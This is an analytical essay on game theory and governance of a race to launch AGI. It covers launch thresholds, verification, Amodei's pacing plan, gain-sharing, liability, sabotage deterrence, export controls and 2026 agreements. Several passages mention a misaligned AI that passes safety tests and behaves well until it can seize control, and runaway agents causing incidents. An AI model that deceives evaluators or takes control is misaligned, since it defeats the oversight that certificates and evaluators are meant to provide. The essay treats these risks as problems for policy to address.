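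Doubling D to 200 leaves the lower threshold at 1.25 and raises the upper one to 51.25. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone and only increases the number of cases in which they launch at a loss. If a side also believes it is safer than its rival, the saviour premium lowers the threshold for launching first further.

The paper's printed condition for a gap between the thresholds contains an algebraic slip, since it includes V, which appears in neither threshold. The thresholds imply that the gap exists when D is greater than sI/((1 − 2s)q). If the loser gets nothing, any positive D is enough. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, with I at 1 and q at 20%, D has to exceed 2.5. The correction doesn't weaken Tan's argument, because any real catastrophe would do damage far greater than 2.5 times the cost of launching.

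### What the rival does if one side waits

Tan and the LessWrong author use nearly the same payoffs but reach opposite conclusions because they differ over what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes that the other side launches, whereas in the LessWrong author's stag hunt the other side may wait too.

In Tan's example with V at 10, launching is worth −13. Waiting is worth −20 if the rival launches and 0 if it doesn't, so on average it is worth −20r, where r is the chance that the rival launches if the developer waits. The developer should launch only if r is above 65%. This threshold is 97% if V is 2 and 25% if V is 20.

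The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt in which each side already expects the other to launch. Below the lower threshold, neither side should launch even if it expects the other to. Just above the upper threshold, each side should launch even if it expects the other to wait, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two thresholds, the best choice depends on r.

This also explains the disagreement about whether danger can deter developers from launching. If D rises from 100 to 1,000 while V stays at 10, the developer should launch only if r is above 96.5%. A worse catastrophe gives a developer more reason to wait unless the rival is almost certain to launch. Tan's result that D makes no difference comes from setting r at 100%.

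Tan justifies this by distinguishing a race that has begun from the earlier stage that Abraham and colleagues study, when countries can still decide whether to race. But a rival that is developing AGI quickly may not have decided to launch it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days during a race, though it did so to repair a breach, so the pause may be weak evidence of how it would treat a system it believed could win.

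Tan also accepts that the pressure can disappear for a time. If a leader can confirm that its rival won't be able to launch for a long while, it can again consider whether launching is worthwhile in itself. The pressure returns when the leader is about to launch, since a follower that sees this may rush out an unsafe system first. Aschenbrenner similarly worried in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy.

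A developer can be better off waiting even if it is sure the rival will launch, because a second AGI might also cause a catastrophe. Both models leave out this risk by treating the first launch as the end of the race. Suppose each launch has an independent 20% risk of catastrophe, so two launches together have a 36% risk. In the LessWrong example, with W at 10 and D at 90, launching as well would be worth about −32, and letting the rival launch alone would be worth −26. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does.

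The LessWrong author acknowledges this possibility in a reply to a reader. How often it applies depends on how quickly the first AGI gains power. A second developer's AGI adds to the danger if there is still time to launch it, but there won't be if the first AGI can block all others within days. So people who doubt that AGI would bring a quick decisive advantage have an extra reason to hold back.

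### Time to answer a secret advance

A developer doesn't have to trust its rival completely if it can discover a broken promise and respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time two countries would have for this. If one secretly advances, the other can restart its own programme, provided it notices before it has fallen too far behind. The threat of a restart serves as the retaliation that Ash thought was missing.

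In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. A leader that pauses and monitors its rival therefore has more than six months to react.

The less time there is to react, the more monitoring the countries need, and neither will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.89 months. This can happen even if both sides comply, because they keep installing chips during the pause, and the follower could use those chips to advance faster if it cheated. After 18.9 months of the pause, its catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and by month 24 it is 5.74 months.

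If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement is never worthwhile. If both countries also do verified safety research during the pause, they gain more from continuing, and the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which is longer than any of these periods.

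The figures come from an invented scenario and assumed national payoffs, so a government can't use them to predict how long a real pause would last. The general finding that more evenly matched rivals have less time to respond is more useful. In the scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Between rivals that start out equally capable, restraint can last only if a cheat would need a long head start to gain a decisive advantage. Fearon's argument that AGI wouldn't easily overcome nuclear deterrence makes that condition more plausible, because a country that fell a few months behind could still defend itself.

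In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement would benefit both countries and each could catch the other cheating. Both may still race because each expects the other to.

### Evidence about whether rivals would stop

A board can learn which game it is playing by asking whether it would launch if it knew that every rival would wait. If the answer is yes, the board is in a prisoner's dilemma at its current estimate of q, and it can't honestly say that only the rival is forcing it to launch. If the answer is no, it prefers restraint, and its case for launching depends on r. The directors should answer before they discuss the rival, and a company that would wait could say so publicly. Rivals would have reason to doubt a statement that required no sacrifice, but less reason if the company also gave up revenue or admitted inspectors.

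To predict what the rival would do, an adviser should look for sacrifices that show how it judges the risk. The warnings about loss of control in official Chinese publications are consistent with a government in a stag hunt, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma could publish the same words to slow its competitors. It would be better evidence if the rival delayed its own strongest model or moved computing power from capability research to safety work. The adviser also needs to know whether the rival could launch during the proposed delay. If it couldn't, Tan's assumption is wrong for that period, whatever the rival intends.

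The most direct test is how rivals react to a real pause. Anthropic gave its competitors a chance to overtake it when it paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. If they bring launches forward, that is evidence for Tan's assumption, and if they delay models that were ready, that is evidence for a stag hunt. An adviser should compare their release dates with their plans from before the pause, because a launch that was already scheduled isn't a response to it. Ordinary product releases are still weak evidence of what the same companies would do with an AGI, because the prize and the danger would both be much larger.

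Experiments offer limited evidence. In an AI race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran, players responded to each other's unsafe moves in a way that looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since players in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason, within a single round, to care what the other does. People who opened with an unsafe choice also tended to keep choosing unsafely.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which strategies would spread among players who copy whatever pays best. In their main simulation, always playing unsafe did best when the risk was low. Starting unsafe and then copying the opponent did best at the middle level of risk, and starting safe and then copying did best at the highest. So a player who copies the opponent can end up in either a race or mutual restraint, depending on the first move. But the simulation, like the experiment, leaves out any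 risk that one player's mistake poses to the other.

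## Reducing the pressure to launch first

Developers feel pressure to launch first because they believe that a rival will launch anyway and that coming second would be terrible. Governments and developers can try to change either belief, or make launching first less attractive. The table sorts the main remedies by what each changes in a developer's decision.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to agree |
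|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits with verification | Each side's confidence that the other will hold back | All the rivals |
| Pacing rules | The speed of every developer under the rule | At least one government |
| Sharing the gains | The value of coming second | The likely winners |
| Resilience | The harm a winner could do | Nobody else |
| Liability | The cost of a reckless launch | A government with authority over the developer |
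| Threats of sabotage | The chance that a bid for dominance succeeds | Nobody else |
| Export controls | The rival's speed | Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment |

### Agreed limits and what inspectors can check

In the earlier stag hunt, with q at 20% and D at nine times W, each side had to be 44% sure that the other would hold back. Inspections can supply some of that confidence. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 40% chance that its rival will keep to an agreed limit. If inspectors who would discover a secret programme 70% of the time search and find nothing, the government should become 69% sure of its rival. Even if the inspectors would miss a secret programme 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise its confidence to 45%, just above the 44% it needs.

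A government that thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe needs to be 80% sure. Its inspectors would have to catch at least five cheats in six, and the rival must not know where they will look. So how good an agreement's inspections need to be depends heavily on how much each side fears coming second.

Large computing sites are the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and inspectors can compare chip sales and power bills with what a country has declared. Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. That separation is harder to believe in late 2026, when companies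 use the same models to serve customers and to speed up their own research, so an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing.

Better methods are much harder to detect, because a small team can develop them without a large site. They also weaken any limit on computing power. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit could achieve after two years what would take nine times the computing power today. Inspectors would also struggle to find a stolen copy of a model, or to tell how freely a company uses its models internally. They can't certify that a system is aligned, because even its developer can't.

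Embedded evaluators, outsiders working inside a company, could check some of what satellites miss. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, report incidents, and confirm that the company was keeping its promises. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

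Karpf doubts that such evaluators can be independent without government authority behind them, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A law could give evaluators authority that companies couldn't revoke, but it couldn't quickly produce enough skilled evaluators.

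An evaluator from a hostile country who sees enough of a laboratory's work to check a limit may also see enough to help their own country copy that work. So governments would probably start by counting chips and leave the use of evaluators to each country's own regulators.

Tan recommends combining verification with a share of the gains for the loser, because a follower that sees the leader about to launch may rush.

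### Amodei's plan to slow every developer

A pacing rule would slow all the developers it covers, so none of them would fall behind another by complying. Amodei proposed a plan for this in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration in AI research. It has three steps, which he says don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has.
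2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each country keep its deterrent. He also argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow down, but a country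 that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals every month.

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace frontier development. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

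The speed limit is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes that the law set a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

A fixed wait would slow an intelligence explosion far more than it slows ordinary development. Suppose each model takes four months to build and helps with the next one as soon as it is finished. A 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by almost half, and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. However capable AI becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day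 wait at most four.

A company could get around the speed limit by improving its current model through many small updates and claiming that none of them counts as a new frontier model. Only someone inside the company could tell whether that was true, so enforcing the limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work when it postponed pretraining its next model. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the claim that investors will punish any delay.

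### Support for pacing and objections to it

Amodei's competitors responded warmly in September. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed that AI needed some slowing or supervision, according to Guancha's Chinese-language report *Whether or Not AI Hits the Brakes, China Gets Dragged In* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared.

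David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. He added that giving up some performance for reliability was good business. Both companies did later slow some of their work without a law requiring it, which supports his point. But customers don't pay for safety work they never see, and a company that does this work alone may lose its lead to a competitor.

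Karpf worries more about who writes the rules. He thinks Amodei wants the government to require the tests that Anthropic already runs, which would give the company an advantage, and he expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position on government enforcement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf would still object to a law that the industry had designed.

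Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's proposals don't go far enough, though he supports much of what they ask for. He points out that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If more careful work can't make superintelligence safe, slowing down postpones the gamble without improving the odds much. Mowshowitz also argues that by racing to the front to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race.

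Competition with China is the most common reason for rejecting any American limit on AI. Amodei fears that if the United States restrained its AI expecting China to do the same, and China did not, China could gain a geopolitical advantage. Guancha reports that he would therefore require strict verification and protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near future.

How serious this problem is for a developer depends on where its closest rival is. In the earlier launch-or-wait example, launching now was worth 80 and waiting was worth 90 − 48r. Suppose r, the chance that a rival goes first, is 30%, with 20% from a domestic rival and 10% from a foreign one. Waiting is worth about 76, so the developer should launch. If an American law holds back both domestic companies, r falls to 10% and waiting is worth about 85, so the developer should wait even though China has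 done nothing.

Congress has not passed such a law. Stanton reports that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, will control both chambers from January 2027. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Sharing the gains with the loser

Giving the loser a larger share of the gains shrinks the suicide region, in which developers launch at an expected loss. Let s be that share, V the value of an aligned AGI and I the cost of launching. Launching first is better than following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2s)(1 − q)). Launching first is better than nobody launching when V exceeds (I + qD)/((1 − s)(1 − q)).

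The region disappears when these thresholds are equal. Removing the 1 − q from both and cross-multiplying gives:

I(1 − s) = (I + qD)(1 − 2s)

Collecting the terms that contain s gives s(I + 2qD) = qD, so the loser's share must reach:

s = qD / (I + 2qD)

If I is 1, q is 20% and D is 100, this is 20/41, or 48.8%. The table shows how the thresholds converge.

| Loser's share | Launching first is better than following if V exceeds | Launching is better than nobody launching if V exceeds |
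|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 47.7 |
| 48.8% | 51.25 | 51.25 |

Tan reaches the same share by asking how the gains must be split for developers to launch only if the two sides together gain from it. The share is close to half whenever the expected loss from catastrophe is much larger than the cost of launching, so for AGI the winner would have to split the gains almost equally.

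A smaller share still helps when the rival isn't certain to launch. If V is 10 and the loser gets nothing, a developer should launch only if it is more than 65% sure that the rival will launch during a delay. That threshold rises to 83% if the loser gets a 25% share, and to 96% if the loser gets 40%.

Companies could share the gains through a "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the original version, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. To reduce the pressure to launch first, some of that money would have to go to the company's rivals. The companies could also exchange shares before anyone wins, so that the loser owns part of the winner.

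A promise to share the profits from AGI depends on the winner keeping it. If AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, nobody can make the owner pay, and if it doesn't, coming second isn't so bad in the first place. Such a promise is therefore most credible between companies that will still be subject to the same courts afterwards. Governments also fear domination more than poverty, and half of the profits wouldn't protect a country from a rival's weapons.

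### Riding out a rival's success

A country can reduce that fear by becoming harder to dominate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They don't aim to win the race or restrict its pace.

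Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as missiles on submarines. An enemy couldn't destroy all of these missiles in a surprise attack, so neither side had to fire first to avoid losing its weapons. The equivalent for AI might include backup computing sites, well-defended networks and military command systems that keep working during a cyberattack.

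In the stag hunt, a government needs to be 80% confident that its rival will cooperate. Resilience could lower that towards 29%, the level needed if losing did no harm, and the rival wouldn't have to agree to anything. Resilience would also make inspections easier to rely on, since they would no longer have to catch almost every cheat.

Resilience has two limits. Some defences look threatening to rivals, as missile defences did in the Cold War, because a country that can block retaliation can attack more safely. Resilience against a rival's weapons also may not protect anyone from a misaligned superintelligence. Stronger networks would help against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but resilience mostly reduces the harm from coming second and does less to reduce q.

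### Liability for a reckless launch

In Tan's model, the shared harm of a catastrophe deters nobody from launching first, but liability falls only on the developer that launches. If the payment after a misaligned launch is L and the loser gets no share of the gains, launching first is better than following only once V exceeds:

(I + qL) / (1 − q)

In the example with V at 10, a liability of 35 is enough to make a developer prefer to follow. If the loser also gets a quarter of the gains, 15 is enough. To ensure that developers launch only when both sides together would benefit, the liability L has to be twice D, or 200, because each side loses D in a catastrophe.

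No developer could pay that, because D is the cost of a global catastrophe, which is far more than any company or government owns. If the catastrophe kills everyone, or AI takes permanent control, nobody will be able to sue. A developer that knows this can ignore the liability when it considers the worst outcome, which matters most.

Tan's solution is to collect the money before launch. A developer would place a large sum with an independent custodian, or issue a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the money if it launched without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. The penalty would therefore deter launches more than Tan's formula implies, because in the formula the developer pays only if its AGI is misaligned. A guaranteed loss of 7 discourages a launch as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 35.

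But the certificate would be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a misaligned system may pass them. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals might also decide the deposit was worth paying.

Tan argues that even penalties for smaller disasters make an existential one less likely, because a developer can't know beforehand which kind a misaligned system would cause. This argument is reasonable if the same precautions prevent both, but it doesn't work for a system that behaves well until it can take control, since there would be no smaller disaster to punish.

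Ordinary liability for harm is therefore useful alongside safety rules but a poor substitute for them. Amodei takes this position and wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI law. Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible. None of this would bind a developer in another country.

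### Threats to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. They believe the major powers are already vulnerable to such attacks. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

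The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how the threat could work. With q at 5%, W at 10 and D at 90, a state that launches alone expects to gain 5. Suppose its rival would respond to the attempt with an attack that has a 50% chance of stopping the project, leaving the state with a loss of 5, and a 2% chance of starting a war as bad as a catastrophe. The expected value of trying to launch alone then falls to −1.8, so a state that expects the attack should hold back if its rival does.

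The rival also has to be willing to attack. If it does nothing, it expects to lose 14. Attacking cuts that to 8.8, so the threat is credible. But if the chance of war were above about 8%, attacking would be worse than doing nothing, and the first state could ignore the threat. The threat of sabotage deters best when both sides think sabotage is unlikely to lead to war, and either side could be wrong.

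Katzke and Futerman explain that such a conflict could escalate because a nuclear power that attacked a rival's unfinished project might convince itself that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. A non-nuclear attack could be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. They conclude that a state can avoid a serious risk of conflict only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't detect its project or believe they can win the race themselves.

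Mutual assured destruction also had a clear trigger, since everyone could recognise a nuclear attack. Nobody has defined the point at which a commercial data centre becomes a bid for dominance. A government might attack too early because of a false alarm, or too late. Bombing a data centre leaves the researchers, their methods and any copies of the model stored elsewhere, so sabotage may delay a project by only a few months.

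### Export controls

Export controls are meant to extend the leader's lead by slowing its rival. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei has urged Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres in other countries. Amodei also wants tighter limits on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Mowshowitz supports three chip-control bills that Amodei backs, though he hasn't read them in full.

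A longer lead makes the race safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. Export controls may also reduce the chance of an agreement. Beijing called one plan a Cold War script even though it included an invitation to cooperate, and the *Qiushi* essay on AI governance blamed export controls for weakening trust.

A developer or government can weigh the two effects with the launch-or-wait formula. Suppose r is 30%, the chance of an agreement during the delay is also 30%, and a launch after an agreement is worth 95. Waiting is then worth about 81, slightly more than launching now at 80. If export controls halve r but cut the chance of an agreement to 5%, waiting is worth about 83, so the controls help. If they instead reduce r only to 25%, waiting is worth about 79, so the controls make launching now the better choice.

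Controls can also make an existing agreement more durable. In Gan's model of a US-China pause, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up if it cheats, so the leader has more time to respond. A government could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections and restore them if it found cheating, though it would have less to offer if it treated the controls as permanent.

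### What governments and companies have agreed

By early December 2026 the main American agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that they should set up:

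- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls are working.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

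The accord might help lower a signatory's q, because outside auditors and directors could notice problems that the launch team missed. But it does little about the pressure to launch first, because it sets no limit on speed and no penalty for breaking a promise, and it doesn't cover Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer. A company that announced these controls and then failed to run them might face claims that it had misled its customers or investors, but those claims would arise under existing law, not the accord.

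The most concrete step between the United States and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to establish it around Xi Jinping's state visit in September. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, before the visit, experts thought the two presidents were unlikely to agree to slow AI down. A hotline doesn't slow development, but it could help a government explain that an attack by runaway agents was an accident and not an act of war, which would make escalation less likely. It works only if governments choose to use it, and it places no duty on companies.

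Trump and Xi also spoke of joint guardrails for AI. Their statement is not a treaty, so it doesn't legally bind either government or its developers. Its value depends on whether officials later add specific limits and a way to verify compliance.

In UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du support this kind of narrow cooperation. They argue that the two countries have a common interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before these spread through shared software and supply chains, even if the countries don't trust each other, share their best models or slow down. But they also say reporting is difficult because everyone benefits when a laboratory discloses a failure, while the laboratory bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

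The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, has more signatories, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. These are political promises that nobody can enforce. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), reports that the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

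### The antitrust suit over slowing down

American competition law may limit what companies can agree among themselves. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The suit doesn't bind anyone unless a court rules for the subscribers or the companies settle, but it may already discourage lawyers from approving talks between competitors.

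Antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own, even if its competitors do the same, but it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Good intentions may not justify such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Agreeing on methods for testing models is therefore legally safer than agreeing on a launch date or a limit on training.

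Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can improve its own safety without an exemption but may need one to agree on a pause with its rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

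A law that required every company to wait would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with each other. In a stag hunt, the most useful thing a company could say is that it will wait if its rivals do. Until there is such a law, that offer is close to what the subscribers say is illegal.
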